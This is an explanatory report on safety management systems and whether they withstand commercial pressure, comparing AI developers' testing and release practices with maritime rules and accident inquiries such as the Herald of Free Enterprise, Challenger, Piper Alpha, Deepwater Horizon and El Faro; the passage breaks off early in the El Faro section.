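# Safety management systems at AI developers, and whether they hold when staff are under commercial pressure

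## What is a safety management system, and what would it mean for one to hold under commercial pressure?

A safety management system is a company's documented safety procedures together with the responsibilities, reporting, audits and reviews meant to make them work. International rules require shipping companies, airlines and aircraft manufacturers to have one. It covers the whole organization, unlike a technical standard for a single machine or part. It specifies who carries out each safety check, who may waive one, and who is told when someone skips one.

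Under the older approach, regulators set fixed technical requirements and companies met them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how aviation moved away from this between the late 1990s and the 2010s, as the industry realized that meeting design standards could not prevent accidents in which people, procedures and equipment interact badly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, published its first safety management manual in 2006 and made safety management systems an international standard in 2013. Shipping moved earlier. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, urged governments to apply its *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993) no later than June 1998.

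AI developers are latecomers to safety management. They have published frontier safety frameworks, policies on how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards they then require. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the use of established risk management for such models remains comparatively limited.

A later edition of IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* defines a safety management system as a structured and documented system that enables company personnel to carry out the company's safety and environmental policy. The 1993 text required such a system without defining it. The American aviation rule, eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), has a fuller definition, which describes the system as formal, organization-wide and "top-down". A top-down design makes sense when senior managers want staff to follow the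 procedures. But if those same managers order staff to skip a test, the order has the same authority behind it as the safety policy. A system can hold under commercial pressure only if some part of it can counter such orders from above.

### The usual parts

ICAO's *Safety Management* (2013) divides the system into four components and twelve elements, while the shipping code lists six functional requirements. The two lists overlap heavily, and both start with a policy, which is the easiest part to write. Under the American rule, the policy must set safety objectives, commit the resources to meet them, specify what staff must report and define the behaviour that leads to discipline. It must also include a code of ethics that applies to all staff, including managers and officers, and makes safety the organization's highest priority.

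The named responsibilities matter more. The "accountable executive", who signs the American policy, must have final authority over operations and control both the money and the staff. This is the accountable manager, the senior person who answers for the whole system, and the requirement stops a company from giving the title to a safety officer with no budget. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which becomes applicable on 26 November 2026, adds that a manager may delegate responsibilities (functions and activities) but not accountability. Both texts also require the company to identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. This probably protects against commercial pressure more than the code of ethics does, because it settles in advance who can decide that a shorter test is enough.

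Hazard identification is the central analysis in a safety management system. In the American version, staff describe the system they are about to operate, list what could foreseeably go wrong, and estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is. They then decide what level of risk is acceptable and design a control. Before putting the control in place, they must judge whether it will bring the risk to an acceptable level. The company must repeat these steps for each new system, revised system or new operating procedure, and whenever it finds through monitoring that a control doesn't work.

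The results become written procedures. The shipping code requires valid copies wherever staff need them, prompt removal of obsolete ones, and review and approval of every change by "authorized personnel". It lets the company choose those people.

The company then has to check whether staff follow the procedures. The IMO requires reports of accidents, hazardous situations and "non-conformities", which include deviations, meaning departures from a written safety procedure that the procedure does not permit. The American rule adds a confidential channel through which employees can report without fear of reprisal, and companies that both design and build an aircraft must send the aviation regulator a summary of those reports every six months. Internal auditors compare what people do with what the documents require. In shipping, auditors should be independent of the area they audit, unless the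 company is too small for that. Finally, in a management review, the accountable executive compares results with objectives and sends any failed control back to hazard identification.

### Safety cases and safety culture

Unlike a safety management system, which is about the company, a safety case is about a product in a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety frameworks. The safety case and the management system depend on each other. An argument that a model is safe to release usually rests on test results, and the management system makes it likely that someone ran those tests properly and in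 full.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. They criticise the safety cases AI researchers have proposed so far for concentrating on the decision to deploy, when the method should run from early development to decommissioning. A management system can fail in the same way if it has a complete manual and all the required signatures, but nobody has changed a decision because of them.

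Safety culture is what people in an organization habitually believe and do about safety, including when no one is checking. ICAO's *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* is one chapter of a manual that has a separate chapter on culture, and the 2025 amendment requires the safety policy to promote a "positive safety culture". The preamble to the shipping code attributes the end result to the commitment, competence, attitudes and motivation of individuals at all levels, which is close to saying that culture decides everything. That may well be right, but a company can write a manual in a month and can't create a culture that way, and an outsider can check a rule much more easily than an attitude. A system that works only where the culture is already good adds little protection when staff are under commercial pressure.

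### Frontline staff and the pressure on them

Frontline staff at an AI developer include the engineers who train models, the evaluators who test them for dangerous abilities, the security staff who guard the model files against theft, and the people who make the models available to customers. A ship's crew shares the danger of a bad decision to sail, but when an evaluator signs off a short test, most of any resulting harm falls on strangers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object that many technical approaches to AI safety push responsibility down to frontline developers or out to users. Making evaluators responsible without giving them the power to stop a release is bad for them and for the public.

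In a hypothetical case, an evaluator's written procedure requires ten days of testing before any new model is released. She learns that this model will ship in four days. No one has found a problem with it, but the last six days of tests have not been run.

The pressure on her is a commercial instruction, which here means an order, deadline, target or incentive that is given for business reasons and that she cannot meet without departing from the procedure. It could be a direct order, such as a manager telling her to stop on day four and sign. This is the crudest form and the easiest to deal with, because she has a specific order to refuse and knows who gave it. If she asks for it in writing, there is also a record.

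An impossible deadline can force a tester to drop tests. When training finishes late and the company has already announced the launch date, less time is left for testing, which comes last. Her manager can truthfully claim that he never told anyone to break a rule, and because she chooses which tests to drop, the deviation looks like hers. Kroll and colleagues list permanent rush among the cultural hazards that accident research has identified and the technology industry has not learned from.

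She may also feel pressure without anyone saying anything to her, because her bonus or promotion depends on the launch. In that case nobody gives an order, and perhaps nobody makes a conscious decision. She may sincerely conclude that the first four days covered everything important. Kroll and colleagues argue that such incentives shift effort towards making the product work better and away from risk assessment, which people in the organization see as a source of cost and delay. They add that staff may keep performing the rituals of risk management after these have stopped reducing risk.

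The most awkward form is the rewritten procedure. On day two, people with the authority to do so change "ten days" to "four days", or to "an appropriate period". The model then ships on time and in full compliance, and an auditor who compares conduct with the document will find nothing wrong. Such a change can be proper, since better tools might do in four days what used to take ten. It is improper if the reason for it was the launch date rather than evidence about the tests. The American rule requires a risk assessment when a company develops operating procedures, ICAO has a similar element called "the management of change", and the shipping code requires approval. None of these provisions requires the approver to have no stake in the launch.

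### Drift, refusal and regulation

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to treat repeated deviations as acceptable because they have caused no accident. The idea comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) identifies four mechanisms behind it. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof, so that those who urge caution must show that the product is dangerous. People take past success as evidence of safety. Divisions between departments keep warnings from those who could act on them, and outside overseers grow too close to the companies they oversee. All this can happen without anyone acting maliciously or weighing lives against profits. It is a reason to worry about the second and third four-day test as well as the first. The paper is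 based on three disasters chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and Barkett and colleagues accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

Stop-work authority is a rule that any worker may halt a job they think is unsafe, without a superior's permission. Offshore drilling and construction companies commonly have one. It goes further than a right to report, because work can continue while a report waits for review. It is also broader than the shipping code's "overriding authority" to put safety before any instruction from the company, which only the ship's captain holds. At an AI developer, the job might be a training run or a release. The rule would have to specify which jobs it covers, because otherwise an evaluator might stop her own testing without affecting the launch.

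Management-based regulation requires a company to write and follow its own safety plan, whereas other regulation prescribes each measure. The shipping code takes this approach because no two shipping companies are the same, so it uses general principles and broad terms. The approach is attractive for AI because the methods change quickly and many of the experts work at the developers. Its weakness is that the company writes the standard by which others will judge it. A regulator can require the company to have a plan and staff to follow it, but if the plan allows four days of testing, a company that tests for four days has complied. Barkett and colleagues make a harsher version of this criticism, arguing that AI developers define, conduct and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them.

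### Five conditions

A system can hold even if the model ships after four days. Someone with authority to accept the risk may examine the missing six days, decide that the remaining danger is tolerable, and put their name to that decision. The failure is the case where the test shrinks and nobody entitled to decide ever did, or where the only person who decided was the one who needed the launch. Five conditions separate a system that constrains people from one that merely describes what they ought to do:

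1. A specific rule. The procedure must contain something an outsider could check, such as a number of days, because "adequate testing" will shrink to fit any launch date.
2. Power to refuse. Someone who does or checks the work must be able to decline and thereby stop it, because otherwise the person who knows most about the danger can only give advice.
3. A route past the person giving the order. Staff need access to somebody senior who does not answer for the deadline, because an objection that ends on the desk of the manager who set it will usually lose.
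4. Consequences for that person. A manager who orders a deviation must stand to lose something by it, because he otherwise collects the benefit of an early release and leaves the risk to others.
5. An outside check. Somebody whom the company cannot overrule must examine both the rules and the conduct, because a company can rewrite its own procedure and then pass its own audit.

These criteria are a standard for judging a system, but they are not a tested theory, and the support for them is uneven. The shipping code contains some version of the second, third and fifth: the captain's authority, a designated person ashore with direct access to top management, and certificates issued by a government or its delegate. Barkett and colleagues draw similar demands from the accident record. They want safety staff to be outside the chain of command that has to deliver the product, and to have authority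 to delay a release without that chain overruling them. They also want written answers to every safety objection, and evaluators whom the developer does not fund.

The fourth condition has the least precedent in these texts. The 1993 code sets no penalty for a manager who pressures a captain, and the American rule requires a disciplinary policy but lets the company decide its contents. Barkett and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to both the first and fourth conditions. If drift works through people following rules, more rules and more accountability are unlikely to be enough on their own. The rewritten procedure supports their objection, since a precise rule doesn't help the evaluator once her superiors can change the number, and a penalty for breaking it never applies. Protection against that form of pressure depends mostly on the third and fifth conditions.

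## How does the shipping industry's safety code protect a captain who is told to sail?

The ISM Code gives a ship's captain overriding authority on safety, and a separate rule in the main treaty on safety at sea forbids others to interfere with the captain's safety decisions. Governments adopted the Code after accidents in which managers ashore were as much at fault as the crew. The best known was the loss of a British ferry in 1987.

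### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. As the ship gained speed, water poured onto the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), gives the death toll as 193, although the official report lists 188 confirmed deaths. A judge, Mr Justice Sheen, led the inquiry with four assessors and delivered his report on 24 July, according to Hansard (1987), the record of Parliament. Britain set up the MAIB as a result of the inquiry.

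The company, Townsend Car Ferries, had written procedures. The assistant boatswain was supposed to close the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin. A written instruction made the officer in charge of loading responsible for checking that the doors were secure, but officers had come to think it was enough to check that somebody was at the controls. Another order required the officer of the watch, who was often also the loading officer, to be on the bridge about fifteen minutes before sailing. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge. The company's standing orders required him to assume that the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did, so he assumed it was.

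Closing the doors took less than three minutes, and Sheen asked why the loading officer did not wait. He explained that officers always felt under pressure to leave as soon as loading finished. He cited a memorandum of August 1986 in which the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge told his staff to put pressure on the first officer if he was too slow. "It's 15 minutes early for us," the manager wrote. The memorandum set a commercial deadline without mentioning the doors, so neither the manager nor his staff had to think about them.

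The company's captains had seen the danger before the disaster. In 1985, after another of its ferries had sailed with its doors open, a captain asked for bridge lights to show whether the doors were shut. Managers passed the request around and wrote jokes on it, one asking whether captains needed a light to tell them that the crewman was "awake and sober". They turned down further requests in 1986, then fitted the lights within days of the disaster. Captains had also complained in writing that ships were carrying more passengers than the law allowed. Sheen heard of at least five earlier sailings with doors open, and found that managers knew about some of them and had not warned the other captains.

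He suspended the captain's certificate for one year and the chief officer's for two. But he found fault at every level of the company, from the board of directors to the junior superintendents, and wrote that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected it. He could not penalise the directors in the same way because their jobs did not require certificates, and a later manslaughter prosecution failed.

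Nobody ordered the captain of the *Herald* to sail with the doors open, and a right to refuse would not have helped him, because he thought they were shut. The case is better evidence for requiring that captains' warnings reach senior management and that outsiders audit the company. The managers who received the captains' warnings could dismiss them with a joke and did not have to tell anyone more senior. Nobody outside the company was checking whether its procedures made sense or whether its officers followed them.

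### From the inquiry to the Code

Britain changed its own law first. In Hansard (1990), the transport secretary listed the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations among the measures that followed Sheen's recommendations. Internationally, IMO's assembly called in 1987 for guidelines on managing roll-on, roll-off passenger ferries such as the *Herald*. The foreword to IMO's *ISM Code* attributes this decision to growing concern about management standards, and to accident investigations that had revealed "major errors on the part of management". It does not name the *Herald* disaster, which is the obvious case, though probably not the only one the drafters had in mind.

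IMO published guidelines for ships in general in 1989, revised them in 1991 and turned them into the Code in 1993. Most of the Code's clauses use the word "should", but the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) makes them binding. Passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers had to comply from July 1998, and most other cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's volume) or more from July 2002.

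### Overriding authority

Clause 5.2 matters most to a captain under pressure. It requires the company to state in its safety management system that the captain has "the overriding authority and the responsibility" to make decisions about safety and pollution, and to ask the company for help. A manager who punishes a captain for using this authority is therefore contradicting the company's own policy. But because the clause also gives the captain responsibility, the company can point out that a captain who gave in, sailed and lost the ship was free to stay in port.

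How much the clause protects a captain depends on how the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, interprets it. The Maritime Authority of the Cayman Islands' *ISM Safety Management System Reviews* (2026) requires a "clear and unequivocal" statement of the captain's authority, but describes that authority as a right to deviate from the company's system "in time of crisis". The Code has no such limit. A captain in port with a bad forecast is not yet in a crisis, and will be in one only if the ship sails. The registry was probably thinking of a captain who has to break a procedure to save the ship, rather than one who refuses an order. Still, a company that copied the phrase into its manual would give its captains a weaker right when commercial pressure is strongest.

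The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026, preserves the master's overriding authority even when nobody is on the bridge. It requires a human master in every mode of operation but allows the master to work from a control centre on land. Da Luz examines the code in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* and argues that the person named as responsible also needs accurate information, time to act on it and a working means of intervening, or there is a "capability gap" between what they answer for and what they can do. Da Luz is writing about remote control, but the description also fits the captain of the *Herald*, who had full command of his ship but did not know that its doors were open.

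### The designated person, reports and audits

A captain who disagrees with the operations department can bypass it and contact the designated person ashore, who has direct access to top management. Under clause 4, this person also monitors the safety of each ship and makes sure that it gets enough resources and support from shore. If the *Herald*'s owner had employed one, the request for indicator lights could have reached the board without going through the managers who were joking about it.

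The Code sets no qualifications for the designated person. An early British notice, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 40*, calls the role highly important but adds only that the person should have good experience of ship operations. The Cayman guidance is stricter and calls for a taught course of at least two days, covering topics including legal issues and "self-preservation". It also discourages companies from hiring an outside contractor for the role. A company that does so needs the registry's written acceptance and must show that it will avoid conflicts of interest.

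The Code requires the designated person to monitor and report upward, but management decides what happens next, and the designated person has no veto. If the operations manager is pressing a captain to sail and the chief executive doesn't know, one call to the chief executive may settle the matter. If the chief executive is behind the pressure, the designated person has no one higher to turn to inside the company, and works for the people he or she would be criticizing.

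The code requires the company to define in writing the responsibility and authority of everyone who manages, performs or checks work that affects safety, so it should be possible to establish whether an operations manager had the authority to tell a ship when to leave. The company must also give captains the support they need to do their job safely. A later amendment requires enough crew for "all aspects of maintaining safe operations on board", which is directly relevant to a ferry whose loading officer had to be in two places at once. Many owners hire a management company to run their ships but keep control of the money or the schedule. In that case, guidance from the Maritime Authority of the Cayman Islands asks for documented safeguards, agreed between the owner, the managers and the designated person, so that the owner's control does not lead to breaches.

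Under the Cayman guidance, the crew should record any non-conformity and report it to the designated person, who monitors the company's response. This works well for a broken pump but less well for a telephone call pressing the captain to sail, because the Code defines a non-conformity as a failure to meet a specified requirement and asks for objective evidence of it. Pressure that stops short of an order may not break any specified requirement.

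The company must also audit itself, on board and ashore, at least once every twelve months, with up to three months' grace in exceptional circumstances. The managers responsible for the audited area then have to correct any problems the auditors found. This is sensible for most defects, but if the auditors find that the operations department pressures captains, the head of that same department has to correct it.

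### The SOLAS rule on the master's discretion

Unlike the protections described so far, which work through the company's own management system, SOLAS regulation V/34-1 applies to people directly. shipinspection.eu's *SOLAS regulation V/34. 1 makes it illegal for a person to compromise* reproduces the rule, which forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" from preventing or restricting a master's decision that is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. What is necessary depends on "the master's professional judgement", so a manager can't defend interfering simply by showing that the weather turned out fine.

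The inclusion of charterers is important because a charterer, who hires the ship to carry a cargo, often has the strongest interest in the timetable but usually has no duties under the ISM Code. The Code addresses the company that operates the ship. The rule also covers more ships than the Code does. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Annex B* (2026), draft guidance on new British navigation regulations, lists the rule among the provisions that apply to all ships, including fishing vessels and pleasure craft.

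A treaty binds governments, so each country has to create its own offence and penalty. Britain did so for an earlier, narrower version of the rule in *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (BAILII, 1997), which protected only decisions necessary for "the safe navigation of the ship". In September 2026 the government opened a consultation, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Proposed Merchant Shipping Safety of Navigation Regulations 2027* (2026), whose proposals include small changes to the existing offences and penalties for breaking the navigation rules.

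### Certificates, audits and detention

The flag state enforces the Code through two certificates, each valid for up to five years. If the company passes an audit, the flag state issues it a Document of Compliance, which covers only the types of ship named in it. The flag state then checks that each ship operates in line with the approved system and issues that ship a Safety Management Certificate. The company must pass a further audit every year, and each ship must pass at least one between renewals, normally between the second and third anniversaries of its certificate.

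Flag states can delegate these audits, and many delegate them to classification societies, private bodies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. The shipowner pays the society and can usually move to another one, so the society has its own commercial interest. Britain delegates less. Under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Annex B* (2025), draft guidance on the ISM Code, the agency remains directly responsible for auditing British ships and their companies. It may let others audit a company whose British ships are a small part of its fleet, but not if the fleet includes a passenger ship.

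The same draft includes a table of audit times, meant only as a guide for planning. A yearly audit takes six to eight hours for a cargo ship company and eight to twenty-four for a passenger ship company. Renewing one cargo ship's certificate takes six to twelve hours on board, including an emergency drill, and the agency notes that its surveyors might not visit a British ship for up to three years. In a single working day, an auditor can confirm that the manual contains the statement on overriding authority, ask the captain about it and read a sample of reports. But discovering that somebody pressured a captain by telephone eight months earlier would take luck or a captain willing to talk.

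The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *ISM* (2025) records that this guidance was part of a consultation that ran from 17 July to 13 August 2025. The consultation led to the Department for Transport's *The Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2026* (2026), which replaced the 2014 regulations. The draft guidance states that the reform does not alter the requirements of the Code, so the captain's own rights stay the same. Under the guidance, every owner must give the government the name and contact details of the designated person, even if another company runs the ship, so that an official who hears of a problem knows whom to call.

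The most severe penalty is withdrawal of the company's Document of Compliance. The flag state should withdraw it if the company does not request its annual audit or if there is evidence of "major non-conformities". These are deviations that seriously threaten people, the ship or the environment and need immediate correction, or failures to apply the Code effectively and systematically. When the company loses its document, all the associated ship certificates are withdrawn too. Because this could stop a fleet from trading, the penalty is hard to use against one manager's bad decision.

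Certification does not transfer responsibility to the auditor. IMO's *Verifying compliance with the ISM code* states that a successful audit does not relieve the company, the master or anyone else of their duties.

Countries can also inspect foreign ships that visit their ports, which is called port state control. Inspectors ask for the ship's safety management certificate and a copy of the company's document of compliance. If they find serious defects, or a crew that clearly doesn't follow its own procedures, they can detain the ship until the company fixes the problem. Detention is a fitting penalty for a company that pressed its captain to sail, because the company loses the time it was trying to save. It also doesn't depend on the flag state, which may be thousands of miles away and earns fees from the ships it registers.

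### A captain ordered into bad weather

Suppose a cargo ship has finished loading and a severe gale is forecast for the night. The operations manager calls the captain and says he wants her to leave by eight o'clock, because the charterer will cancel the next contract if the ship is late.

A captain who is told to sail might look first for a rule. The Code requires procedures for key operations on board but sets no limit for wind or waves. If the company's own manual sets one and the forecast exceeds it, she is following procedure by staying in port, and the manager is asking for a deviation. Without a limit, she has to defend her judgement against the manager's. That is a more uncomfortable argument to have with an employer, although SOLAS protects her judgement.

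The captain can refuse to sail, and the ship stays where it is. This power is the strongest part of the arrangement because she needs no permission and does not have to prove that the voyage would end badly. Clause 5.2 also allows her to ask the company for help, which leaves the manager answering a request about safety.

If the manager persists, the captain can call the designated person, who can take the matter to the top of the company that evening. She should also put the exchange in writing, as a report under the safety management system if it fits the definition, and otherwise in an email asking the manager to confirm his instruction. Many managers would probably withdraw the instruction rather than confirm it. She can also contact the flag state or the port's inspectors. An inspector who came on board could detain the ship if he found grounds, but an auditor from the flag state is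 more likely to take up the matter at the next audit than before eight o'clock.

Nothing in the Code protects a captain's job, so the company's easiest response to a captain who refuses to sail is to replace her. SOLAS forbids anyone to "prevent or restrict" her decision, and a threat of dismissal could well count as restricting it, but she would have to prove that afterwards, possibly in the courts of a country she has never visited. An anonymous report to CHIRP, a British charity that collects safety concerns from seafarers and aircrew in confidence, says that charterers' contracts on some short-sea routes require ships to berth on their starboard side whatever the wind, tide or current, and that this has led to damage. It also says that captains who ask for extra tugs face an "inquisition", and that the contracts provide for the removal of captains who do not follow the charterer's instructions.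 One person's account can't show how common such contracts are, but if it is accurate, they give shore staff a decision that SOLAS expressly forbids charterers to restrict.

Ship insurers also acknowledge that some captains are reluctant to use their authority because of possible repercussions. *Guidance notes for videos*, training material from the International Group of P&I Clubs, the mutual associations that insure shipowners against liability claims, advises managers to assure captains in advance of their support "without the threat of consequence". This is good advice, but insurers would have little reason to give it if captains could already rely on the clause in the manual.

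The manager who gave the order risks less than the captain does. In a country where restricting a master is an offence, a prosecutor could charge the manager if somebody reported the call and could prove what he said. The Code's certificates belong to the company and the ship, so losing them would hurt the manager only through his employer, and the flag state would need evidence of something more serious than one voyage that did not take place to withdraw them. The manager risks more if the ship sails and is lost, because investigators will then read the emails. If a replacement captain takes the ship out and it arrives safely, the manager has kept the contract, and the only record of what happened may be the first captain's report to the designated person.

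## How did commercial pressure defeat written safety procedures in other accidents?

Five of the most thoroughly investigated accidents of the past forty years happened at organizations with written safety procedures. They are the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988, the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout in 2010, the sinking of the cargo ship *El Faro* in 2015, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In each case somebody had the authority to stop the work. The pressure to continue came mostly from schedules, costs, customers and habit, and the people under it often believed they were following the procedure. Investigators did not trace any of the five to an explicit order to break a written rule.

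Like the disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, these cases can show how procedures fail but not how often, because nobody holds a public inquiry when a captain waits in port for a hurricane to pass.

### Challenger: engineers asked to prove the launch unsafe

Before every shuttle flight, NASA held a flight readiness review that moved up through four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, managers at NASA's regional centres reviewed those certificates, the programme manager in Houston reviewed them again, and an associate administrator chaired a final conference about two weeks before launch. Senior managers encouraged staff to report any later problems. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that NASA had followed these steps for *Challenger* in a procedural sense.

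The weak point was a rubber O-ring seal in the joints of the solid rocket boosters. NASA had known since 1982 that the joint had no reliable back-up and that its failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a seal on an earlier flight had eroded, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had the authority to waive the constraint and did so for six flights in a row. Neither the programme manager nor the associate administrator knew about the constraint or the waivers.

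On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The coldest seal on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers had found black soot behind it, which meant that hot gas had got past. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, asked for a teleconference with NASA. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule "on the eve of launch", and that the rule might keep NASA from flying until April.

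Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then decided to recommend the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

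Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of a normal readiness review. Lund said the same, and admitted he had not noticed the change until days later. Nobody could have met this standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a commission member, pointed out that five of the seals had not failed, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers had evidence that cold made failure more likely, which under the usual rules should have been enough to delay the launch.

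Feynman also found that managers thought the shuttle was far safer than engineers did. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website by a former spacecraft engineer, recounts that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions. A manager who sincerely believed the lower figure would naturally expect engineers to prove that a flight was dangerous. The essay also quotes Feynman's warning that people alter safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" to keep flights on schedule.

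The witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA applied. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this, and Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer".

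Thiokol had the power to refuse, because Hardy had said he would not overrule it. But that power belonged to managers who wanted to keep NASA as a customer, and the engineers could only advise them. McDonald kept arguing after the decision and was told his concerns would be passed on as advice.

The engineers also had no way to bypass the managers who wanted to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell the programme manager about the dispute. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned the programme manager about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. The launch director later testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. A written temperature limit would have helped too, but Mulloy's six waivers suggest that it would have worked only if someone outside his project had to approve each exception.

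### Piper Alpha: permits nobody checked and platforms that kept pumping

Britain had already tried putting one person in charge of each offshore installation, like a ship's captain. In 1965 the drilling rig *Sea Gem* collapsed in the North Sea, killing 13 people, and the inquiry recommended that each rig have "a 'master' or unquestioned authority". Parliament followed this recommendation with the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971, which required every installation to have a registered offshore installation manager, responsible for the safety of everybody on board.

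Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that Occidental Petroleum operated, had a permit-to-work system. A maintenance crew needed a signed permit before starting a job, and operators were not supposed to restart the equipment until the crew had returned the permit and somebody had checked the work. On 6 July 1988, fitters removed a safety valve from a pump, covered the opening with a metal plate, and ended their shift without replacing the valve. That evening the platform's other pump stopped. The night shift knew about a permit for maintenance on the first pump but not about the separate permit for its valve, and they tried to start that pump. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that flammable liquid had most probably leaked around the plate and exploded. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

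Cullen found that staff routinely departed from the permit procedure. They signed off jobs without inspecting them, and they did not reliably discuss unfinished work when shifts changed. A worker had died on the platform the year before in an accident that exposed similar weaknesses, and the company had not corrected them. No manager needed to encourage this normalization of deviance, because the situation itself created commercial pressure. Occidental had kept the platform producing during a large programme of maintenance and construction, and losing both pumps threatened to shut production down, so the night shift had a strong reason to get one running quickly.

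Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared pipelines with Piper Alpha and kept producing after the first explosion. Each platform's installation manager had the authority to shut it down. On Claymore, a senior colleague urged the manager to stop, but he consulted company staff ashore while production continued. Shutting down a platform is expensive, and it takes a long time to restart. Cullen criticized both managers for waiting and found them badly prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own.

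Two men had the power to refuse but didn't use it in time. They had no specific rule that a major fire on one platform meant an immediate shutdown on the others. With such a rule, neither would have had to decide alone, with poor information, whether the emergency justified the cost of shutting down.

A government inspector visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire, but Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to test how safely the company ran the platform. Britain later required a safety case for each offshore installation. It also moved safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which had an interest in oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

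### Deepwater Horizon: the right to stop work that nobody used

BP, which was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and Transocean, which owned the rig, had both given the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* stop-work authority. No one had stopped the job when oil and gas surged up the well and exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people.

The crew was closing the well temporarily so that the rig could leave. To check whether the cement at the bottom was holding, they ran a negative pressure test, which meant reducing the pressure inside the well and watching for signs of fluid entering from the rock. The pressure in the drill pipe should have been zero, but it was about 1,400 pounds per square inch. After some discussion, the crew accepted a harmless explanation for the pressure, repeated the test through a different pipe and decided that the well had passed.

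The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate found in 2011 that federal rules did not require this test, and that neither company had a written procedure for running it or interpreting the result. In the well's last days, BP's engineers had also changed the plan for closing it several times without formally assessing the risks. The crew could therefore follow the plan and still do something dangerous. In terms of the five conditions, the crew lacked a specific rule requiring them to stop at a given pressure reading.

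The well was weeks behind schedule, and renting the rig cost BP around half a million dollars a day. On the morning of the accident, BP sent home a contractor's team that had been waiting to run another test on the cement, because BP's own criteria allowed it to skip that test. The commission found that many of the companies' risky decisions had saved time and money, but its chief counsel said he had seen no instance of a person consciously choosing money over safety. Both findings can be true, because when every day costs half a million dollars, people probably accept the cheaper option on less evidence, even if nobody mentions the cost.

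A separate investigation by the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the blowout. The crew had convinced themselves that the test was good, and stop-work authority is useful only to a worker who thinks something is wrong. Fear may also have played a part. In a survey of Transocean's crews shortly before the accident, nearly half thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

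The rig was also legally a ship and had both a captain and an installation manager. During the emergency, there was confusion about which of them could order the rig to disconnect from the well.

### El Faro: a certified system and a captain with full authority

Of the five cases, the *El Faro* is the closest to a captain being told to sail into a gale. The ship left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015 and sank near the Bahamas two days later in Hurricane Joaquin, killing all 33 people on board. TOTE Services operated the forty-year-old cargo ship, according to *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The company and the ship both held valid safety management certificates, which a classification society had issued for the Coast Guard.

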